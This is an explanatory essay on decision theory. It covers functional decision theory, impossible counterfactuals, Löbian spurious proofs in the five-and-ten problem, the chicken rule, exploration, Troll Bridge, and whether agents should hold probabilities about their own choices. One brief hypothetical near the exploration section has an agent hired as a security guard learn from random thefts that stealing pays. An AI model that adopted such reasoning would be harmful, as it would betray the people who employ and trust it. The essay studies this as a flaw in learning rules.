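This explains how a person could know such things, since people can readily consider what a sentence would mean if its words were used differently. But the agent still needs a way to choose among interpretations. If "two boxes" is interpreted to mean taking one box, the function does return "two boxes" and box B is probably full, so the agent needs some reason to disregard that interpretation. Kocurek agrees that the problem remains in this sense, since only some interpretations are reasonable and context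 determines which. He also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which dependencies to assume, by finding which earn the most utility across typical situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They add that their agent only has to answer questions such as how a predictor's prediction would change if her function had a different output, which does not require a theory of all impossible suppositions. People handle such questions fairly well. They notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their actions relate to what others expect. So workable methods must exist, even if nobody can yet write them down.

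The comparison with mathematicians is limited. A mathematician can stop once she derives a contradiction from her supposition, because she has shown that it is false. If an agent derives a contradiction from "my function returns 'two boxes'", she still needs to know how much money she would have received if it had.

Ordinary human practice is better evidence, and restricting the theory to a narrow class of questions does make the problem easier. But people hardly ever know what function they use to make decisions. When someone asks what her employer would expect if she were the type to leave early, she is imagining being a different kind of person, which is possible. The success of such reasoning may not carry over to an agent that has read its own program.

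### Supposing a different function

Perhaps the agent should also imagine being a different kind of agent. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory like this, which they call FDT′. An agent who follows it has a list of functions, works out how much utility she would get if she used each one to make her decisions, and imitates the best. Her actual function, d, carries out this search and is not on the list.

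Suppose the list contains "always take one box" and "always take both". The predictor has a model of d, the function the agent runs. FDT′ replaces the function in the agent but not in the predictor's model, so when the agent imagines running "always take both", the prediction doesn't change and taking both boxes looks better by $1,000. To get the answer that Yudkowsky and Soares want, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts as if d always took both boxes. But d is a fixed function that doesn't always take both, so the agent is again supposing something impossible.

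Schwarz does not see why the agent should have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem. Such agents could exist, even if they don't follow functional decision theory. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent follows their theory in every hypothetical, but don't explain why.

Kocurek develops this into an argument that most agents don't need impossible suppositions. "The agent's decision algorithm" can refer to one particular function, or it can describe whatever function the agent happens to use. Similarly, the number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. If the phrase is read as a description, "the agent's algorithm returns 'two boxes'" is false but possible, because the agent could have used another algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading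 is arguably enough to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the lesion problem. It also suits people, who are unsure how they make decisions and should take that uncertainty into account.

This reading avoids the trouble with FDT′ when the predictor learned about the agent by examining her, because if she had used another function, the predictor would have examined that one. The reading helps less with copies that have a separate history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on different sides of the universe that independently arrive at the same decision theory. If a member of one species had used a different function, the other species would have been the same. Functional decision theory is supposed to let the two species cooperate, which requires both choices to change together.

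The two readings also come to the same thing for an agent that is sure enough about its own function. Kocurek calls the condition Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function that the agent actually uses, and let δ̂ stand for whatever function it uses in the situation under consideration. With ‖ for "on the supposition that", the condition is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ favors a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ favors a) = 1

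Whichever way the agent supposes that its function favors action a, it remains certain that it would be using its actual function, δ. If δ does not favor a, the supposition is therefore impossible on either reading.

Few people satisfy this condition. Kocurek mentions someone who has learned her algorithm from years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of her theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. The condition is more reasonable to assume for an artificial agent with access to its own source code, the kind of agent functional decision theory was meant for. The condition also conflicts with Daniel Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is. Huang and Wen build this principle into their logic. An agent that follows it would sooner imagine having a different program than imagine its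 own program returning something else.

### Choosing the program from outside

Another way to avoid impossible suppositions is to treat the decision as a search over programs. The environment is a program that takes the agent's policy as an input and returns a payoff, and the best policy is the one with the highest payoff. In Python, Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor might look like this:

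```
def newcomb(policy):
    prediction = policy()
    box_b = 1_000_000 if prediction == "one box" else 0
    choice = policy()
    return box_b if choice == "one box" else box_b + 1_000
```

The program calls the policy once for the prediction and once for the choice. A policy that returns "one box" earns $1,000,000, and a policy that returns "two boxes" earns $1,000. We can ask what `newcomb` returns for a different policy just as we can ask for the square of a different number. Causal decision theory corresponds to overwriting `choice` after the prediction is made. That would be the right model if a cosmic ray that the predictor could not foresee might strike the agent's circuits.

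The search removes self-reference by replacing each occurrence of the agent's policy with an empty slot. This works here because the programmer wrote `policy()` on the line for the prediction. A real predictor would be a brain or unfamiliar software, with nothing to mark the part that models the agent. Finding that part is the same problem as finding the arrows in the graph.

If an agent inside the environment runs the search, a good predictor will model the search as well as the candidate policies. But the search is not one of the candidates, just as d was not on the list in FDT′. Replacing the policy in both places then assumes that the predictor responds to each candidate as if the search had selected it.

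In *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory*, Stephen Casper argues that questions in decision theory are about what source code an agent should be running. He imagines a designer outside the universe who uses causal decision theory to pick the code for an agent inside it. The designer is a dualistic agent with no copies of itself to worry about. It should pick functional decision theory, because the predictor will respond to whatever code it picks.

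Chris Leong, in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, asks why anyone should trust this advice if it shows that causal decision theory was a mistake. He answers that people have to start reasoning from somewhere. They can begin with causal decision theory, find that it does not recommend itself, and revise their views until they are consistent. He calls this at least a plausible way to deal with the circularity, though he is not sure it is the best.

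A commenter on Casper's post objects that an agent using functional decision theory chooses the output of the algorithm it already has, not which algorithm to have, and that the two choices can differ. Suppose a being called Alpha reads agents' source code, rewards agents whose code picks the first option in alphabetical order, and punishes agents who reach the same choice by any other computation. A designer who knew about Alpha would install the alphabetical rule. A functional decision theorist would agree that this is the most useful code to have, but would still call it irrational.

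The commenter also describes a case in which it is too late to choose any code. Someone will pay an agent $1,000,000 if the state of the universe one minute ago logically implied that the agent raises its hand now. Someone else will pay it $1,000 for keeping its hand still. A functional decision theorist raises its hand. It thinks its deliberation determines what its program returns, and therefore what the earlier state implied, though it does not think it is changing the past or the program. So choosing code from outside gives the theory's answer in many problems, but it does not explain how an agent with fixed code should reason from inside.

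### Doing without impossible worlds

Taylor's robot, which has learned that its source code is "A", is in that position. Taylor thinks a satisfactory theory of impossible worlds is unlikely, because reasoning about them eventually leads to a contradiction. She offers two alternatives.

One approach is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. On this view, there are only the actions the robot takes and the observations it receives. While the robot is deciding, it doesn't yet know what it will do, so it can look for true statements of the form "if I take X, I get at least $10". These are material conditionals, which are false only when the first part is true and the second part is false. The robot takes the action with the highest payoff it can guarantee.

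This alternative leaves the robot's source code unedited in its world model, and relies on the robot not having worked out what the code returns. Once the robot knows that it took X, every conditional that begins "if I take Y" is true, including "if I take Y, I get a million dollars", so it loses the comparison that guided its choice. An observer with a faster computer may know what the robot will choose before the robot does, and will then be unable to use these conditionals to judge whether it chose well. Taylor considers this relativism a serious drawback. Another danger is that the robot will prove what it is going to do while it is still choosing.

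Taylor prefers her other alternative, which lets the robot's source code depend on its policy. A robot that took Y would then have had a different program, "B", so the hypothetical replaces "my code is 'A'" with "my code is 'B'". The resulting world is consistent, but what the robot reads in it strangely depends on what it would do afterward, whereas what an agent sees usually depends only on what it has done so far.

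The past would also be different. If the code had been "B", the programmers would have written "B", and something must have led them to. Taylor expects this chain of causes to end in a different random event, different initial conditions, different laws of physics, or a different location for the agent in the world. She accepts that nothing yet determines which version of "B" the robot should imagine.

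One commenter objects that such a world may be very unlike the real one, and gives the example of an agent that has often chosen between a left path worth 10 and a right path worth 5, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, the agent has to imagine a world where its program goes right despite all this experience. In the most plausible such world, these choices might be very rare, and the right path might well be worth 100. The agent would then go right and get 5. Taylor replies that the alternative is stranger still, because someone who sees an agent go right should conclude that it was not simply maximizing its reward, rather than that maximizing its reward led it to the worse path.

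Another commenter proposes a smaller change, in which "B" is the same as "A" except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as a specific version of her idea. The smaller change keeps the imagined world closer to the real one, and it resembles supposing that addition has an exception for 6288 and 1048. But the programmers would still need a reason to write the exception, and Taylor warns that an environment could punish agents whose code contains such special cases.

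## What goes wrong when an agent can prove what it will choose?

Once Taylor's robot knows what it will do, it can no longer compare its options by material conditionals, because every conditional about an action it won't take is true. An agent that chooses by searching for proofs can go wrong even before it finishes comparing its options. It can prove that it will take the worse option, and then take that option because of the proof.

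### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. In a mixture of Python and English, the programs are:

```
def universe():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5: return 5

def agent():
    search a long list of proofs for one which shows that
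        if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
        if agent() = 10 then universe() = y
    if the search finds such a proof with x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10
```

The agent and its environment are both programs, and quining lets each refer to the other's source code. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get by taking the $5 and by taking the $10, where each payoff can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though it is hard to see how there could be such a proof.

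The proofs are in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express claims about what a program returns and about which sentences PA itself can prove. Write □P for "PA proves P". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if PA proves that P would be true if it were provable, then PA proves P:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though we trust that whatever PA proves is true. For example, let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that claim, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

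For most sentences P, PA cannot derive P from "PA proves P". It sometimes can when P is about an agent that acts on proofs, for example "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x > y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, which makes the second half of P true, because a material conditional is true whenever its first part is false.
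5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This argument relies only on the source code of the two programs, so PA can reproduce it, which means that PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. (A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length covers searches that are long but finite.)

Step 2 depends on self-reference. P is about an agent that responds to proofs, so a proof of P would lead the agent to do what makes P true. A proof of the twin prime conjecture would not make the conjecture true, because proofs have no effect on prime numbers.

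Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The claim that the $10 bill is worth nothing is a spurious counterfactual, since PA can prove it only because the agent leaves the bill on the table. The agent has made no logical mistake, and everything it has proved is true. Thinking for longer wouldn't help, because the proof would still exist.

People don't seem to have this trouble. In MIRI's web edition of their text, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows that she will take the $10. If she imagines taking the $5, she may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still takes the $10. The agent above has an equally absurd belief about the better option, and acts on it. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect machines inferring their own actions to be a big practical problem. The example interests them because it is unclear how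 the agent should reason, even though it knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum.

### The order of the search

The agent's program is slightly rigged, since a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer program would accept any proof about what the two bills yield and take whichever bill yields more according to that proof. Its choice would then depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because proving that each bill yields its face value takes only a few lines.

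Vladimir Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this depends on the universe being simple. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's 2009 forerunner of functional decision theory.) Suppose the universe runs a long computation before it pays out the $10. A genuine proof of what the $10 bill is worth has to follow that computation, so it gets longer. A spurious proof that favors the $5 can ignore the computation, so it stays about the same length and may now come first in the agent's search. If the computation ended in a payout of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent to the right choice, so an agent can do well for a while without reasoning well.

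In the post's main example, a separate engine searches for a proof and gives it to the agent. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid and shows that some action is best, takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and the alternative yields 10. The engine looks only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that anything else yields at most 5. If it found one, the agent would take action 1, and the proved statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the engine finds it and the agent gets 5.

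Vladimir Nesov comments that the engine differs from an ordinary prover only in ignoring the natural proofs. This is troubling for anyone who hopes to make an engine safe by checking its work, because the agent verified every line and the engine still determined the action through which valid proof it supplied.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies what an agent needs to know to fall into this trap. He writes out the argument line by line and marks the two places where the agent goes from "there is a proof" to "I will find that proof". To take these steps, the agent has to know something about the order of its own search, for example that it would find a proof that the $10 is worth $0 before any proof that it is worth something else. These steps can't always be available, because the agent could then also prove that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

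He then considers agents that know their search order completely. Such an agent has a list of possible payoffs for each action. It goes down the list and records the first payoff that PA proves the action yields. After doing this for every action, it takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 yields 0. The agent would then write down 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill, and take the $5. So if PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent wouldn't take it, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove that it won't. If the list for the $10 bill started with 10 instead, the agent would write down 10 and take that bill.

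Benson-Tilsen proves that if the agent knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only lists that guarantee the best choice are those whose top entry for every action is at least as high as any payoff the agent could get. That entry can be a fictitious infinite payoff. If PA proved that the agent won't take some action, it would then also prove that the action yields infinity, and the agent would take an action marked with infinity. Since PA proves only truths, this never happens, and the agent writes down only true payoffs.

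### Playing chicken

Benson-Tilsen's solution amounts to a rule that Nesov had already worked out, which tells an agent to "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Its common name is playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule. Slepnev builds an agent around it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It can therefore tell whether a search for a proof would ever succeed. Slepnev's agent uses it as follows:

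1. If the formal system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find a payoff for each action that the system proves the action yields. Give up if some action has no such payoff.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

In the five-and-ten problem, this breaks the Löbian argument at its second step. Suppose PA proved that the $10 bill is worth $0. PA also proves from the universe's source code that the bill is worth $10, so PA would prove that the agent won't take it. The agent would then take it and get $10. A proof of the spurious sentence would therefore make the sentence false, so Löb's theorem no longer applies.

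Slepnev proves that the agent also does well in Newcomb's problem. From the source code of the universe alone, the system proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and that taking both yields $1,000. Suppose it also proved that taking one box yields $42. The two payoffs for one box conflict, so the system would prove that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would respond to that proof by taking one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. If the system proves only truths, then, it proves only the correct payoffs, and the agent takes one box.

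This is the example of blocking given earlier. The agent never actually carries out the first step, provided that its formal system is sound.

One limit of the guarantee is that it covers only problems where every action has a provable payoff. Slepnev says that games between players with different payoffs often lack provable payoffs, and he has no good solution for those games.

The guarantee also depends on the oracle, and no real computer can have one. Slepnev wanted it because earlier versions of the agent stopped searching at an arbitrary proof length, and an agent without a limit might stop at a spurious proof before it reached a genuine one. Real provers also miss some proofs. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant describes a prover that fails to prove "I take 5" but does prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The chicken rule isn't triggered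 because it checks for a proof of the simpler sentence, and the longer one is enough to complete the Löbian argument.

An agent might learn its choice without any proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a bill's number just before taking that bill, and at no other time. A scan of its brain would therefore reveal which bill it was about to take. A rule about what PA can prove from source code doesn't apply to an agent that reads such a scan.

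Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even where it works, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He adds that it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its program would keep the rule.

### Actions with little or no probability

For an agent that reasons with probabilities and is certain to take the $5, the same problem appears as the undefined ratio described earlier:

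P(I get $10 | I take the $10) = P(I get $10 and I take the $10) / P(I take the $10) = 0/0

This is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knows its own program is certain of what the program returns. Some philosophers think an agent should have no probabilities for its own acts while it deliberates. The obvious probabilistic version of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one leading framework for probabilities over mathematical sentences, this rule may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

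An agent can still go wrong when it is slightly unsure what it will choose. People often suggest that a realistic agent will always have some doubt, if only because its hardware might fail. But as the cosmic-ray example showed, the ratio may then give the value of having damaged hardware. If an agent would take the $10 only after a fault that costs $8 to repair, it values taking the $10 at $2 and sticks with the $5. Making the fault rarer wouldn't change that, because the probability of a fault cancels out of the ratio. Uncertainty about the problem doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

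A more promising remedy is ε-exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. If it believes the $10 bill is worth nothing, it will eventually take the bill by chance, get $10, and correct its estimate. An agent that plays similar games often enough can learn realistic values this way, provided its hypotheses are rich enough to describe its environment. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

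Garrabrant points out that an agent that keeps exploring will eventually do something irreversible, such as shut itself off. The agent could instead simulate worlds in which its random numbers came out differently and learn from those, but this works well only if the environment doesn't also respond to what happens in the simulations.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration, because exploration shows what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who won't steal. A rare, random theft may have no bad consequences for the agent, since the interviewer can't foresee it and may not think it worth punishing. The agent could learn from this that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see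 this in the code and not hire it.

Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent with its own random numbers, and the agent usually takes one box. When the agent explores by taking both, the copy is almost certainly not exploring, so box B is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. It learns that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more and starts doing so regularly. The copy does the same, so box B is now usually empty and the agent gets $1,000 a round. When the agent explores by taking only box B, it almost always finds nothing inside, so it has no reason to switch back.

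The exploring agent ends up behaving like a causal decision theorist. In the discussion of his 2012 post, cousin_it gives this as the usual objection to adding randomness. All copies of the agent would need the same random numbers to prevent this, and arranging that amounts to telling the agent where its copies are.

In a comment on *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposes a subtler version in which the agent explores with an infinitesimal probability, so that in practice it never does. If p is the probability of taking the $10, the agent looks for a proof that its payoff is a linear function of p. The true function is 5 + 5p, and the spurious one is 5 − 5p. If the agent believed the spurious one, it would set p to the smallest allowed value, ε, and expect 5 − 5ε. It would actually get 5 + 5ε, so proving the spurious function would not make it true.

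Garrabrant replies with an example in which two twins run the same program. Each faces the five-and-ten problem, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A twin that can prove they choose alike can prove that the payoff is 5 + 5p. But if it can also prove by Löb's theorem that the other twin takes the $5, it can prove that the payoff is 5 − 5p. If the program takes the $5 whenever it finds two conflicting payoff functions, both twins take the $5, which completes the Löbian argument.

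Gurkenglas answers that the twins have separate sources of randomness, so neither can prove that they will choose alike, only that they almost certainly will. This blocks Garrabrant's proof. But Garrabrant thinks that an agent given its own randomness, which the rest of the world ignores, would in effect evaluate hypotheticals as a causal decision theorist does. If so, the proposal would work for the choice between the two bills but not for problems like Newcomb's, which functional decision theory was meant to solve.

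### The troll under the bridge

Abram Demski's essay *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, that neither the chicken rule nor exploration solves. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If it crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in PA and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes PA is consistent, so the bridge should be safe. But the agent can reason as follows.

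1. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if it has also found a proof that crossing yields something better.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. It can also trace the agent's program and prove that the agent does cross. So PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing yields −10.
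5. So if PA proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10.

The agent also proves that the stream yields 0, and it wades.

It is reasonable for this agent not to cross. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which PA can't prove, and the agent acts only on proofs. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing. In his view, this is the mistake evidential decision theory makes when it advises against smoking because smoking is a sign of a harmful lesion. The agent treats its own crossing as evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

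A commenter thinks the argument sounds sane in plain English: if I crossed, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea, so I must have proved that I am consistent, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski partly agrees, but he compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a fool would make it, so she would probably play the rest of the game badly if she made it. She has to work out where the move leads before she can call it foolish. Otherwise her reasoning may be circular, because the move may look insane only because she avoids it.

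The agent makes a clearer mistake in another version, where it can weigh risks using probabilities and gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. It follows the chicken rule, which makes it take either action, crossing or wading, if it gives that action a probability of zero. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and wades if the two utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

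Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10. Again by Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, so it wades.

This is a bad decision. Let p be the probability that the agent's logic is faulty in the way that would set off the troll. Crossing is worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is better than wading whenever p is below one half. The agent never makes this calculation because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion. It would still refuse to cross if an explosion reduced its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

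Changing the details of the agent doesn't help much. If it crosses when the two options are equal, the troll can blow up the bridge in that case as well, and the same argument applies. The argument also works for an agent that doesn't know every logical truth, as long as it finds this proof and accepts the proofs it finds.

Random exploration fails for a similar reason. Demski sees it as a relative of the chicken rule, under which an agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when the action's probability is zero, or when that probability is below ε. Exploration has a similar effect but uses outside randomness. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, because a random crossing isn't a crossing for a good reason, and the agent concludes from a similar proof that it should never cross deliberately. Demski also considers an agent that uses logical induction, a method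 for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences and improving them over time. This agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

A troll could be set up to punish any agent, which might make the problem seem unfair, but the logical agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first, and it may never have seen an explosion. For comparison, Demski considers a simple learner that explores at random and does no logical reasoning. If the troll punishes its exploratory crossings, the learner may never learn to cross. It will cross if it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, and if it doesn't, it is only responding sensibly to being blown up.

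Demski does not claim that such cases are common, and he allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard. Troll Bridge still poses a dilemma for anyone who uses the chicken rule, because dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was designed to prevent, and these arise in much more ordinary problems.

### Recognizing a spurious proof

If the agent could recognize and ignore spurious proofs, it would not need to be kept ignorant of its choice. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggests that "if P then Q" is spurious if the easiest way to prove it is to disprove P or to prove Q. This test gives the right result for the two bills, where the easiest proof that the $10 is worth $0 relies on proving that the agent won't take it. Slepnev replies that he could lead the agent back into a Löbian trap by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.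 Demski says that Troll Bridge was invented as a counterexample to proposals based on proof length.

An agent can also search over policies, as in the Python program for Newcomb's problem. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could look for proofs about what the universe would pay each policy, instead of proofs about its own program. A proof that this agent won't take the $10 doesn't apply to a different program that always takes it, which clearly gets $10. The approach also works for the probabilistic troll, which never blows up a program that simply crosses, because that program doesn't use the chicken rule.

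As before, the search works only if someone has marked every place where the agent's policy belongs, including the predictor's copy in Newcomb's problem. Slepnev's agent doesn't need the marks. If its formal system can prove that the predictor's copy does the same thing as the original, the agent can work out what its choice implies about box B. But it does this by reasoning about what its own program returns, and that kind of reasoning led the agent with the two bills to take the $5.

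## Should an agent hold beliefs about its own choice while deciding?

The agent that took the $5 had worked out what it would do before it finished deciding. The chicken rule stops an agent from proving which action it will take, and exploration stops it from being certain. Philosophers had already proposed the broader rule that an agent should have no belief about which option it will take, not even a probability.

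In 1977, Wolfgang Spohn stated the principle that an agent should not assign probabilities to her own acts while deciding among them. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) says that this principle was more or less explicit in all of decision theory except the work of Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory. Isaac Levi defended a similar principle with the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) applies it only to the options an agent is currently choosing among. When she is not deliberating, she may assign probabilities to her own acts as freely as to anyone else's.

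### An agent that is certain of its choice

Eve, the evidential decision theorist, shows why this matters. Let p be the probability she gives to taking one box in Newcomb's problem before she compares her options. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that Eve takes one box and finds it full is 0.99p. To evaluate one-boxing, she divides this by the probability that she takes one box:

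P(full | one box) = 0.99p / p

The answer is 0.99 whether p is one half or one in a million, so she gets the same values as before, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box.

If p is zero, the ratio is zero over zero. The evidential rule that Yudkowsky and Soares give Eve skips any act with probability zero, so she evaluates only two-boxing, takes both boxes, and expects $11,000. Lowering p from one in a million to zero reduces her expected payoff by $979,000, even though she knows just as much about the boxes and the predictor.

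Eve would not notice anything wrong, because she was certain that she would take both boxes and she did. If she had started out certain of taking one box, she would have taken one and been correct too. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Spohn's 1977 paper with the general point that extreme prior beliefs can make Eve do anything, whatever else she knows. Carl and Fiona are safe from this because they intervene rather than condition.

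### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn's argument for the ban starts from a common way of measuring probabilities. Suppose that, at a price of $90, someone is equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $200 if it rains. Her betting rate for rain is 90/200, so her probability of rain is 45%.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Wlodek Rabinowicz reconstructs an argument about an agent who is offered bets on her own act. Suppose she prefers act B to act A, but would switch for any gain above $4. For $10, she can buy a bet that pays $15 if she does A. She buys it and does A, since the $5 profit is enough to justify switching. Now suppose the bet costs $4 and pays $6. The ratio of price to prize is still two thirds, but she would make only $2, so she turns it down. Whether a bet on rain is worth buying depends on that ratio, but for a bet on her own act it depends on the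 profit. She therefore has no betting rate for A and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability for A.

Levi uses bets differently. Suppose an agent prefers a to b and is offered a bet on a. She can choose to take the bet and do a as a package. She is then sure to win, so she should pay any price up to the full prize. Her betting rate for a is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do a. Levi also holds that an act isn't available to an agent who is certain she won't do it. Only a is then available, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out. To avoid this, he denies that she should have such probabilities for her own acts, though he doesn't claim that having them would be contradictory. She could have another kind of probability for her acts that isn't used to calculate expected utilities, but he thinks it would be useless to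 her.

Spohn also had a simpler argument, which Alan Hájek quotes at length in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). An agent chooses the act she likes most, however probable it is. The probabilities of her acts therefore can't be inferred from her choices, and a model of her decision doesn't need them.

### Which premises the critics reject

Hájek and Rabinowicz both reject the premise that probabilities are betting rates. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying, and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the probability it was supposed to measure, as does a bet on one's own act.

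Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's argument assumes the agent will do A if she buys the bet. Buying a bet on A is not the same as deciding to do A, and an agent who doubts that she will follow through might not buy the bet. Without this assumption, the argument would also rule out probabilities for what she will do next week, since a bet on those acts also gives her a reason to do them. Most people would find that hard to accept, and Levi explicitly allows such probabilities.

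Levi replies that in his own example the agent can't doubt that she will follow through, because taking the bet and doing a is a single option under her control. This is a fair defense of the example. But it also means that the price she will pay for the bet reflects what she prefers and what she controls, and Levi agrees that it does not reveal how probable she thinks a is. So both sides think that ordinary bets fail to measure the probability an agent assigns to her own act, but they disagree about whether such a probability exists.

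Rabinowicz describes an unusual kind of bet that he thinks could measure an agent's probability for her own choice. The agent must accept or refuse a price and a prize with no idea whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it, so the deal gives her no reason to favor either act. Suppose her probability for A is 30% and the terms are $45 for a prize of $100. She expects to lose $15 if she has to buy, so if she judges the deal by its worse side, she refuses. At $30 she expects to break even on both sides, and she accepts. Rabinowicz admits that people are hardly ever this uncertain about which side of a bet they will get, so his method shows that the probability could affect behavior but doesn't show that anyone could easily measure it.

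Hájek also rejects the steps in Levi's argument that don't depend on bets. A rational agent need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since she may have evidence of her own lapses. Even if she is certain of it, she may not yet have worked out which option is best, so several options can remain open. And someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white.

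James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, denies that a ban on beliefs about one's own choice is needed to prevent bad reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), he agrees that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a fallacy. But he says an agent avoids it as long as the probability of an act doesn't enter into the expected utility of any act. His version of decision theory uses the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent does A, which does not depend on how likely the agent is to do A.

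A similar change would help Eve without turning her into a causal decision theorist. Rabinowicz points out that an agent can have a probability for an outcome given an act without having one for the act, provided that she doesn't calculate the first as a ratio. Eve's original mistake came from dividing by p, so she could keep p and instead take it as basic that box B is 99% likely to be full if she takes one box. She could then be certain that she will take both boxes, still value one-boxing at $990,000, and take one box, contrary to what she expected.

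### Do act probabilities have a use?

The claim that act probabilities are useless is harder to dismiss, because Joyce's reply also gives them no role in comparing options. Rabinowicz answers that a belief need not disappear just because it is useless. If an agent had good evidence last week that she would probably do A, and still has that evidence today, starting to deliberate gives her no reason to drop the belief. The belief may even save her time, since she can avoid thinking hard about options that look bad and that she is unlikely to take.

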